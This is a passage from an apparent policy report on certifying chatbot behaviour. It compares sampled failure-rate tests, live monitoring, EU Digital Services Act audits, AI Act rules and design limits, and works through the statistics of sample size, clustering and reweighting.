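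Gradual release therefore prevents most of the damage from common failures, especially if the provider can restore the old version at once. Ontario's gambling machines must similarly shut down immediately when they detect an error that threatens the integrity of a game. A regulator could also agree in advance which changes a provider may make without fresh approval. Gradual release does not help with a failure so serious that even one case is unacceptable, or so rare that none appears in the sample. Gambling regulators require both monitoring and tests before release, and the case for monitoring chatbots is strongest when monitoring is added to such tests.

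Monitoring, like testing with real histories, requires a person or program to read private conversations. But the provider in the example grades only 0.1% of its outputs, and software can do most of the grading. The betting test needs only a 1 or a 0 for each output, plus the user's group if the auditor is comparing groups, so the provider can keep the text and send the verdicts to the auditor.

Identifying a person in danger requires more than finding failures in a population, because the provider has to connect a conversation to an account and decide what to do. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* states that human reviewers may refer imminent threats against others to the police, but that the company does not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A provider that monitors only to estimate failure rates does not have to decide whether to refer anyone.

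The two purposes are harder to separate when a danger becomes visible only over several conversations. OpenAI's May 2026 update describes a user who shows subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and makes a related, apparently innocent request in another. To recognise such cases, ChatGPT keeps short safety notes for a limited time. A monitor that examines outputs one at a time would miss these failures, but linking conversations requires holding more information about each user. No statistical method removes this trade-off, so the regulator has to decide how much privacy to give up for better detection.

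The provider also controls the evidence. OpenAI defined what counts as a substandard answer, built the detectors, and chose which figures to publish and when. Outsiders cannot check its estimates against the conversations. Meta has likewise supplied the measurements it reports to a court on its housing advertisements. A company under pressure could narrow its definitions or stop publishing a figure that began to look bad.

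British gambling operators also measure their own games, but rules limit this kind of discretion. An outside laboratory has reviewed the declared return, so an operator cannot change it after seeing the results. An annual audit covers the monitoring process, and contracts must state who is responsible for it. Operators must also investigate complaints, which can reveal faults that the calculations missed. Complaints would be less useful for chatbots, because a user who gets bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad.

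Regulators could apply most of these rules to chatbots. They could fix the definitions and the alarm threshold in advance, require the provider to keep complete logs that record the version behind each output, and let an auditor choose at random which entries to grade. A dishonest provider could still leave entries out, so the auditor would also need outside evidence. Gao and colleagues' test can supply it using public access to the system instead of logs, and can reveal an update that the provider failed to report. The auditor would still need the provider's records to find out how the update affected users with long histories.

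## The case for certifying procedures and design limits

Sampling, tests with real histories and live monitoring all rely on outputs that a system has already produced. Supporters of certified procedures and design limits worry more about future outputs, which will come from new versions of the system and respond to users whose histories no auditor has seen. The controls around the model, the range of behaviour that the system permits and the provider's process for changing the system stay the same in all these cases, so an assessor can still examine them.

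Suppose an assistant can make purchases for its users. The provider could have an auditor grade 3,000 purchases and certify that the assistant rarely overspends. Alternatively, it could have payment software that is separate from the model reject any payment above £50 unless the user has pressed a button to confirm it. The assistant then could not make a £500 payment without asking, whatever the user's history contains and whatever the model writes. An auditor could check this without knowing anything about the user, by reading the payment software's code, trying payments of £49.99, £50 and £50.01, and looking for any other route to the user's bank account.

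For failures that are harder to define than an unconfirmed payment, such as bad medical advice, supporters rely on procedures. They want evidence that the provider looks for risks, tests every version before release, records its changes and can withdraw a version that goes wrong. Regulators license doctors in much the same way. Nobody can list every decision a doctor will make over a career, so a licence depends on training, supervision and a process for dealing with mistakes.

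### What auditors must do under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services in the strictest tier, which now include ChatGPT, to pay for their own annual audits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. It requires auditors to reach their conclusions with *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and attaches no percentage to the term. Reasonable assurance is an auditor's judgment based on everything in the file, including interviews, source code and test results. It is therefore different from a 95% confidence bound, which describes how often a formula's bounds would be correct over many samples.

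The auditor also has to estimate the *audit risk*, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It has three parts. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and the rule, control risk is the chance that the provider's own checks miss a problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three:

$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}.$$

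This formula, which the regulation does not require, shows how evidence about controls can replace some testing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that a chatbot's failure rate would exceed 0.1% without any controls, and a 25% chance that the provider's controls would miss this. To keep the audit risk at 5%, the detection risk can be as high as 0.05 / (0.40 × 0.25) = 50%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 50% chance of producing 693 clean outputs in a row, so a clean sample of that size is enough. If the auditor gives the controls no credit, the detection risk must not exceed 12.5%, which requires 2,079 clean outputs. Relying on the controls cuts the sample by two-thirds, but the 25% is a judgment, and a lenient auditor could set it lower.

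Under the regulation's introductory text, auditors of products that use large language models should first assess the provider's controls, then choose tests based on what they find. These tests may include simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The binding text is less demanding. It requires auditors always to test the controls, but to test compliance itself only where they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

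The rules on samples partly address the concerns of people who favour testing with users' own contexts. The provider may not interfere in the choice of sample. The auditor must consider personalization, changes to the service during the year, and groups such as minors, and must justify the sample size in the report. The introductory text suggests either sampling from each group that personalization creates or stating a margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable. But the regulation sets no minimum sample size, no maximum margin of error and no failure rate. The auditor must declare a materiality threshold, the point beyond which deviations would change the conclusion, but may express it in words instead of numbers.

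Under these rules, the audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a provider of its designation, and the auditor has a year from the start of that period to finish. The Commission notified OpenAI of ChatGPT's designation on 31 August 2026, so the first audit report is due by about January 2028. OpenAI will have up to three months after receiving the report to publish it. By then the report will describe versions of ChatGPT from the previous year.

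Other duties apply sooner. The law firm Slaughter and May says OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The firm adds that it has found little guidance on how to do this for a product that changes so quickly. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that designation also lets approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study such risks. These researchers could supply evidence about the service's behaviour that an audit of procedures leaves out.

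### How auditors have tested recommender systems

The platforms that entered this tier earlier have already published audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) analyses four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. All four reports dealt with the same legal duties, but the auditors looked for very different evidence.

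| Platform | Users' control over recommendations | Recognising minors | Advertising based on sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Reported "reasonable accuracy", without figures | Relied on a list of permitted targeting options |
| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Accepted the age that users state | Noted that advertisers are responsible by contract for their data |
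| TikTok | Could not get enough evidence about changes over the whole period | Gave no opinion because of a Commission investigation | Tested that the system blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

EY's comparison on YouTube comes closest to a test of behaviour. It shows that the settings affect recommendations, but not by how much or for how long. That matters because Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer an option for recommendations that do not depend on profiling. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, explains that personal data, such as a user's online behaviour, must not determine what the user sees under this option or in what order. An auditor could check this by giving two accounts opposite histories, switching both to the option and testing whether their recommendations still differ by more than chance. Solarova and colleagues argue that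 the published methods cannot tell whether platforms have stopped profiling or have only reduced the data they use.

The researchers also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted that they could not assess something, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without published statistics. This gives auditors a reason not to disclose what they could not assess. The researchers could not see the confidential annexes, which may describe further tests. They favour an alternative method in which simulated users probe the platforms, but they recommend adding it to ordinary audits rather than replacing them, because simulated users cannot examine a company's governance or security.

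Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and judged them more harshly. On the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, EY wrote that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended, which Holznagel considers a reason to test them. EY's agreement with Meta also ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY often measured Facebook against Meta's own definitions. Campaigners had complained that Facebook did not remember a user's choice to switch profiling off, and Holznagel notes that EY's report did not treat this as a problem.

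Companies can define the same legal term differently. The DSA requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommendations. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, TikTok interprets these as "broad categories of signals", while Snap interprets them as the "primary factors determining output". Two auditors could therefore each confirm that a platform disclosed its main parameters, but have checked quite different things.

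The social network X had the most critical auditor in the first round, FTI Consulting. It then hired a different firm, BDO, according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Of the 75 requirements in BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), 51 received a positive conclusion, with or without comments. For another 14, nothing during the period had triggered the requirement, so BDO assessed only the design of X's controls. BDO did not test the other 10 because the Commission was investigating them. It called its overall opinion "negative" only because of these 10 and said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion means that the provider has not complied, so a reader who sees only the label could mistake missing evidence for a finding against X.

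Supporters of certified procedures can fairly reply that these were poor audits of procedures. The rules allow auditors to scrape live services and attack them, but most of the published reports describe nothing so ambitious. But the platforms choose and pay their auditors, and the law sets no numerical target for those auditors to meet, so cautious audits are to be expected. ChatGPT's first audit will follow the same rules.

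### The AI Act and US bank guidance

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it can discuss such subjects. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life and to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must also choose metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but does not set a figure, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

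Article 43 determines who checks the result. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education, providers assess their own systems. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing assessment.

Providers who follow official European standards, called harmonised standards, can presume they meet the legal requirements those standards cover. A standard could therefore supply the missing failure rate for a particular use. However, the law firm Cooley reports that the original deadline of 2 August 2026 was postponed mainly because key standards were not ready as it approached. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

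Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that listed systems on the market before the new date will have to comply only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. The definition of substantial modification will matter a great deal for products that change every few weeks. The amendment also makes the EU's AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, and of systems whose provider makes the underlying general-purpose model.

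One part of the amendment comes closer to a rule about outputs. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Cooley, the ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that produce such images as a foreseeable and reproducible result and lack adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. For a system with random outputs, both conditions are partly statistical. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a filter, a determined user can reproduce the failure by trying often enough, and the ban doesn't specify what failure rate would make the filter reliable.

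US banks have long checked statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued in April with two other banking regulators, replaces guidance from 2011. It recommends that banks examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happens, and keep monitoring it. It also recommends that people with enough expertise, independence and influence to force changes challenge the model throughout its life. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. The guidance is not enforceable, so a bank cannot face criticism merely for departing from it.

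A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, but not the chatbot that explains the decision to the borrower. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it doesn't cover a fixed filter on the chatbot's answers. Banks still have to decide for themselves what controls these tools need. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

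Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a bank and an insurer, want to apply the same discipline to language models by measuring how the models' answers change with the wording, the user's details or stressful conditions. Their method is based on repeated sampling, but they accept that people can phrase a task in too many ways to test them all before release, so they also recommend controls that operate while the system is running.

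### Products made differently for each customer

Regulators of some other products already certify a range instead of a single item. A surgeon may need a bone plate that fits one patient's skull or jaw, so no two plates are the same shape. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, calls such a device patient-matched if the manufacturer fits it to the patient's anatomy within a specified *design envelope*. The envelope consists of minimum and maximum dimensions, limits on mechanical performance and other relevant factors. The manufacturer also needs a production process that it can validate and repeat. A regulator can then assess the envelope and the process without examining every plate.

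This works because engineers can often calculate which design in the envelope is the weakest. Take a simplified flat plate of length *L*, width *b* and thickness *t*, fixed at one end, with a force *F* pushing down on the other. The greatest stress in it is

$$\sigma = \frac{6FL}{bt^2}.$$

Suppose the envelope allows lengths of 10 to 30 mm, widths of 8 to 12 mm and thicknesses of 2 to 4 mm, and each plate must withstand a force of 100 newtons. Stress rises with length and falls with width and thickness, so the weakest plate is the longest, narrowest and thinnest. Its stress is 6 × 100 × 30 / (8 × 2²) = 562.5 megapascals. If the metal can bear 800 megapascals, every plate in the envelope is strong enough, including those nobody has made yet.

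Chatbots have no equivalent formula. An auditor cannot assume that the longest history is the worst case, because Jain and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues got opposite results for long conversations with no personal content. A provider can state design limits for a chatbot, such as permitted topics, languages and conversation lengths, but without a way to identify the worst case, the auditor still has to sample conversations within those limits.

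The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approves some changes to a device in advance. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* when they apply to sell a device. For software that uses AI, the plan describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This exemption does not cover changes that fall outside the plan or fail its tests.

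For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The retrained software would still have to find at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raise no more false alarms than before. The plan is a procedure, but it contains a claim that anyone with the test scans could prove wrong. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

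Chatbot updates fit this model less well because their effects are hard to confine, as Richter and colleagues' results on toxicity showed. A change plan for a chatbot would therefore have to include tests of behaviour that the update was not meant to affect, and somebody would have to decide which behaviour to test.

The closest precedent for a personalized chatbot is automated financial advice, in which software asks customers about their circumstances and recommends what to do with their money. *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (RG 255, 2016), guidance from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, applies the same legal duties to software as to human advisers. At least one person in a company that offers automated advice must understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithm, though not necessarily its code. The company should document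 the design, test the algorithm before launch and regularly afterwards, and keep records of every change for seven years. If it finds an error likely to cause losses or break the law, it should stop giving advice until it has fixed the problem, and then find and compensate the customers who lost money.

ASIC also expects companies to turn some customers away. A tool that recommends investments without considering mortgages should ask customers whether they want advice about repaying one, and should not continue with those who say yes. Customers who give inconsistent answers should get a chance to correct them, speak to a person, or leave the tool. ASIC is more likely to scrutinise a tool that gives advice to everyone who uses it. In failure-rate terms, this filter shrinks the input domain to the customers the advice suits.

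A suitably qualified person must then review a sample of the advice, with more frequent reviews after launch and after every change. ASIC wants reviewers to use their judgment instead of following a checklist, but it sets no sample size. If a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen pieces of advice and finds nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 5.8%. This is less worrying for a tool that follows a decision tree, because the reviewer can also read the tree, and an error in one customer's file usually reveals a faulty rule that affects every customer with the same answers. A chatbot's good answer to one customer is much weaker evidence about its answer to another, so a regulator that applied ASIC's guidance to chatbots would need to specify a much larger sample.

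### Whether procedures claim anything about behaviour

The main objection to this view, from Levy and Perl, is that documents about procedures contain no falsifiable claims about what a system does. A company can hold every meeting, complete every form and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The published platform audits support this objection, because "the provider assessed its risks" was a statement about the company and could be true whether or not the recommendations were harmless.

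Supporters reply that procedures deal with cases that no sample contains. Suppose users discover a new way to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb. No earlier test could have included it, so a failure rate certified before the discovery does not account for it. A procedure may not prevent the first such answer, but it can determine how many follow by affecting whether anyone receives the report, how quickly the provider can block the method, and whether the next version is still vulnerable. An assessor can test the procedure by reporting an invented fault without warning and timing the response.

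This is a good argument for using procedures to supplement measurement, but it does not show that they can replace it. A company with excellent procedures may still have a high failure rate if its task is hard enough. The evidence connecting good procedures to low failure rates has to come from measured outputs, and none of the DSA audits described above provides it.

A strict design limit can answer the objection more directly because it is easier to refute than a failure rate. Three failures in 1,000 outputs do not disprove a certified failure rate of at most 0.1%, because a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. But if an assistant is certified as unable to spend more than £50 without confirmation, a single unconfirmed payment of £500 proves the certificate wrong. Anyone with a bank statement can supply the evidence without statistical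 analysis.

### Limits that make outputs easier to test

Some design limits remove a source of variation, so the auditor has less to sample. In the notation used earlier, *u* is the user context, *y* is the output, *P* is the distribution of *y*, and *D* is the population of requests and users.

| Design limit | What it achieves | What the auditor still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software rejects forbidden actions | Failure probability of zero for every *u*, if the software works | The software, and any route around it |
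| The model receives no memory for certain requests | Memory drops out of *u* | Whether the system recognises those requests, and whether notes reach the model anyway |
| The model chooses among approved texts | *y* has only a few possible values | Whether it chooses the right text |
| The service refuses requests outside stated topics | *D* becomes smaller | Whether it refuses them reliably |
| The software always takes the most probable token and adds in a fixed order | *P* puts all its weight on one output | Whether a logged request gives the same output again |

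Approved texts suit subjects where the wording matters. A chatbot could answer questions about overdoses with one of 40 texts that doctors have written. The doctors can review all 40, whereas nobody can read every possible free-text answer, and a grader then only has to decide whether the chatbot picked the right one. Making the arithmetic deterministic helps less. It lets an auditor replay a failure exactly, but the single output each request produces may still be bad, and a slight rewording of the request can produce a different one.

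Blocking memory does most to reduce the amount of testing. If the software withholds everything about the user for a class of requests, then

$$P(y \mid x,u,v) = P(y \mid x,v),$$

and tests on blank accounts describe what Ben will get as well as what Ana will. Instead of certifying each demographic group separately, an auditor could issue one certificate for a given mix of requests, and it would hold whichever group sent them, although groups that ask different questions could still have different failure rates. Ontario's rule that a player's history may not influence a slot machine has the same effect, and so does the option without profiling under Article 38 of the DSA, if it works as intended.

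The block is only as good as the software that decides when to apply it. Suppose a chatbot should ignore memory for medical questions, where it fails 0.05% of the time without memory and 5% of the time with it. If the software fails to recognise 2% of medical questions, the failure rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.05\% + 0.02 \times 5\% = 0.149\%,$$

about three times what a test of the blocked version alone would suggest. Auditors therefore need to test the complete product on accounts with long histories. They can also inspect logs of exactly what the model received, since a single stored note attached to a medical question would show that the block had failed.

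Removing memory has a disadvantage for users, because context from earlier conversations can also correct a model's mistakes, as Bensal and colleagues found. A person with a penicillin allergy would also want a medical chatbot to remember it. A provider could use a narrower block, in which a separate check reads only the request and decides whether to refuse it, and the model receives the user's memories only if the request passes. Harmless notes about hiking could then no longer make a dangerous request look innocent, a problem that Guo and colleagues found. But the check would also miss users whose intentions become clear only over several conversations, and OpenAI keeps short safety notes to catch them. The provider could let the check read such notes but no other memories, provided that the notes can never make a refusal less likely. An auditor could test that rule by adding safety notes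 to a blank account and looking for any request that the system refused before and now answers.

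## Whether a test sample represents actual users

A blank account with a few safety notes is enough to test one rule, because the auditor controls every detail that matters to that rule. A failure rate is harder to establish, because it applies to real users only if the test's requests and accounts are similar enough to those in real use.

Supporters of sampled certificates think an authority can specify a test population well enough. In Levy and Perl's proposed procedure, the authority sets the input domain before anyone runs a test, so critics can point out a missing language or an unrealistic mix of topics. The mix doesn't have to be perfect. If a system fails on 0.02% of medical questions and 0.06% of everything else, its overall failure rate is below 0.1% whatever the proportion of medical questions.

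Supporters of testing in users' own contexts doubt that anyone can write down a realistic population of conversation histories. Supporters of live monitoring add that the population keeps changing. Anthropic reported in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that in one week of early autumn, about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was above 5% (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026). A test population with the right share of election questions in September would therefore have had about a tenth of the share needed on Election Day. Metaxa and Engler argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that policymakers and the public can't understand how AI affects politics without continuing measurement.

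### Four ways to build the sample

The easiest method is to write or collect a list of prompts. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good describes a large test of this kind in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). It commissioned the research firm Dewey Digital to ask seven AI services about 63 competitive US races. The researchers used the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions and had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline.

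A test like this needs no private data and no help from the provider, but it covers only the questions on its list. When the researchers added Spanish versions of four questions in September, they found that 32% of Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An English-only list would have missed this. Autocomplete also reflects what people type into a search engine, and they may write to a chatbot differently.

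Testers often deliberately choose difficult cases. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 400 answers from each of six models, using prompts tailored to ten states. It picked the states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or had a history of disputes about them. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the error rate in those states isn't an estimate of the national rate.

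The choice of prompts may be one reason why published error rates differ so much. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. In Dewey Digital's test, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The tests also used different chatbots, dates and graders, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Neither figure would change much if the testers asked more questions of the same kind. At an error rate of 13.9%, the margin of error for 10,000 independent answers is only 0.7 percentage points.

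A synthetic user combines test prompts with a user history. In early 2026, the nonprofit States United collected 402 answers to voters' questions in three states for its study *AI and Elections*. Some came from a free ChatGPT account, some from Google's AI in a private browsing session, and some from Google's AI through an account with a history of visiting sites that cast doubt on elections. Comparing the two sets of Google answers can show whether a browsing history changes them. But one account can't represent everyone who distrusts elections, no matter how many questions the testers ask through it.

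Ma and colleagues chose to test memory systems with 50 invented users because this let them fix every fact about a user in advance, control what the user disclosed, and add more users without compromising anyone's privacy. But the simulator introduces its own errors. When a memory system scored badly, the researchers had to check whether the simulated user had ever mentioned the fact the system was supposed to remember. An auditor who skips this check may blame the product for a fault in the simulator. The researchers' assumptions about people also determine which histories they invent, which is a harder problem to notice.

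Volunteers can test a service with their real accounts. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union, tested whether the grocery service Instacart showed different people different prices. In September 2025, volunteers met on video calls, or in one case in person, to add the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their online carts at the same time and send in screenshots. Of the 437 people who reported prices, 193 supplied usable data. Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items, and the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest.

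Many of the volunteers were Consumer Reports members who had already taken part in its research, and all of them could use a shopping app and take screenshots while on a video call. The researchers acknowledge that this group doesn't represent the US population. That hardly affects the main finding, because two shoppers are enough to prove that a price differed, but it matters more for the finding that age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart made no meaningful difference to prices. That result fits Instacart's account of the experiments as ordinary A/B tests, in which shoppers see different prices by chance. However, a test with 193 people across five shops could easily miss a small difference between groups.

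The study's estimate of the cost to a family is weaker. Basket totals varied by about 7%, and 7% of a household's yearly grocery bill of $17,424 is roughly $1,200. A family would pay that much more than another only if it got the highest total on every visit and the other always got the lowest. If Instacart reassigned shoppers at random for each test, the high and low prices would largely cancel out over a year. The researchers saw each shopper only once, so they couldn't tell whether this happened. Instacart stopped offering the price tests in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so the study changed the company's behaviour even though its sample was unrepresentative.

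Sampling conversations at random from the provider's logs avoids having to recruit people. For its autumn analysis, Anthropic classified 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics or social issues, 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke the company's election rules. If the whole sample came from the United States, 0.01% would be about 25 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 37. Even a random sample this large contains very few examples of a rare request, whereas a tester with a list of prompts could produce 25 in minutes. Anthropic also counted topics, not wrong answers, and decided how to classify the conversations and what to publish.

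| | Written prompts | Synthetic users | Volunteers | Provider logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever is on the list | Invented histories and profiles | Real accounts, but few of them | All recorded use, with few rare cases |
| Main source of bias | Who chose the questions | Who invented the users, and simulator errors | Who volunteers and who finishes | Missing or altered records |
| Cost | Low | Moderate | High per person | Low for the provider, apart from grading |
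| Privacy | No personal data | No personal data | Users consent and choose what to share | Someone or something reads private conversations |
| Independence from the provider | High | High | High | Low, unless an auditor draws the sample |

An auditor can check a provider's log against conversations donated by volunteers. Suppose 300 volunteers each donate one conversation, and the provider doesn't know who they are. If all 300 appear unaltered in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of conversations like theirs are missing or changed. Three hundred conversations are too few to measure a rare failure, so the auditor still needs the log for that, but this check makes it much riskier for the provider to tamper with the log.

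### Why 10,000 conversations can be worth 1,500

The number of conversations can also overstate the effective sample size. Suppose an auditor creates 500 synthetic users and runs 20 conversations with each. The resulting 10,000 conversations aren't independent, because anything in a user's profile that causes a failure in one conversation may cause it again in the next. Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as one user's 20 conversations, a cluster.

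The within-user correlation, ρ, measures how strongly failures in the same user's conversations are related. Suppose 1% of all conversations contain a failure and ρ is 0.3. If one of a user's conversations fails, the chance that another fails is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 31%, compared with 1% if ρ were zero.

Let σ² be the variance of a single pass-or-fail result and *m* the number of conversations with each user. The variance of one user's total is *m*σ² for the separate conversations, plus ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of that user's average:

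$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Without correlation, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which is how much clustering multiplies the variance. In this example it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 conversations carry as much information about the average failure rate as roughly 1,500 independent ones (10,000 / 6.7).

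| Synthetic users | Conversations with each | Total | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.2 | 1,136 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 1,493 |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 60.7 | 1,647 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.2 | 4,545 |

With 500 users, the effective sample size can never exceed 500 / 0.3, or about 1,667, however long the conversations continue. Inventing more users therefore helps far more than extending the conversations with existing ones. Random draws from the logs of a large service largely avoid the problem, because 10,000 conversations from hundreds of millions of people will seldom include the same person twice.

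Clustering can change whether a system is certified. If none of the 10,000 conversations contains a failure, an auditor who treats them as independent will report an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. With an effective sample of 1,493, the limit is about 0.2%, and the system fails a test that requires 0.1% or less. This limit is approximate, and it depends on ρ, which an auditor can't estimate from a sample with no failures. A more cautious auditor can avoid ρ by counting users instead. If none of 500 independently chosen users had a failure, then with 95% confidence at most 0.6% of such users would have one in 20 conversations, and the failure rate per conversation can't be higher than that.

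Questions form clusters too. Dewey Digital's 151,872 answers average about 21,700 per service, or 344 per service for each race. Answers about one race may repeat the same mistake, such as a wrong deadline. If the correlation between any two of a service's answers about the same race were just 0.05, the design effect would be about 18, and the service's 21,700 answers would give about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones.

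One remedy is a model with *random intercepts*, which gives each group its own deviation from the overall average. Analysts of military trials use such models to account for differences between test days, as Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the method to chatbots by giving each prompt its own intercept, so that repeated runs of one prompt aren't counted as separate evidence.

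### From the test questions to the wider population

Repeated runs are useful for some claims but nearly useless for others. AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the difference. NIST's *New Report* defines *benchmark accuracy* as a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* as its performance across the larger population of similar questions.

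Suppose a test has *K* questions and the auditor runs each *r* times. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the average variance between runs of the same question, and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance between questions in how often the system gets them right. The variances of the two estimates are then

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kr}, \qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kr}.$$

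A system might answer half of 100 test questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. Its accuracy is 80%, with a variance of 0.0225 between questions ($\sigma_b^2$) and 0.1375 within questions ($\sigma_w^2$). With ten runs of each question, the 95% margin of error is 2.3 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.7 for generalized accuracy. With 100 runs, the margins are 0.7 and 3.0. The extra runs make the estimate much more precise for these 100 questions but only slightly more precise for questions that aren't in the test.

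NIST compared 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, but not in generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. A regulator who reads only the benchmark result could conclude that one model is safer when the difference comes from the choice of questions. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. This method gave narrower margins of error but rests on more assumptions about the data.

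A compliance claim also needs evidence that the test sample represents actual users, because "questions similar to those in the benchmark" may not be the questions that users ask. If a benchmark contains no questions from people who have moved since registering to vote, its generalized accuracy won't cover them, even with repeated runs or a better statistical model.

When the right groups are in the sample but in the wrong proportions, the auditor can reweight the results. Let $r_g$ be the failure rate that the test found in group *g*, and $W_g$ that group's share of real use. The estimate for real use is

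$$\hat R = \sum_g W_g\, r_g.$$

Dewey Digital's test shows how much this can matter. On questions about how to vote, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven services contributed equally to the 13.9% overall, the other four must have averaged about 7%. But people don't use the seven equally. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, based on the marketing company's panel of chatbot users, found that 70–85% of those who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT gets 80% of real voting questions, Claude and Copilot get 1% each, and the other four share 18%. The error rate for the average question is then

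$$0.80 \times 10\% + 0.01 \times 33\% + 0.01 \times 25\% + 0.18 \times 7\% \approx 9.8\%.$$

The 9.8% figure better describes what a typical voter gets, but 33% is still the relevant figure for someone who uses Claude. The weights are also uncertain, and would change a good deal if they included the AI answers at the top of Google's search results, which reach people who never open a chatbot.

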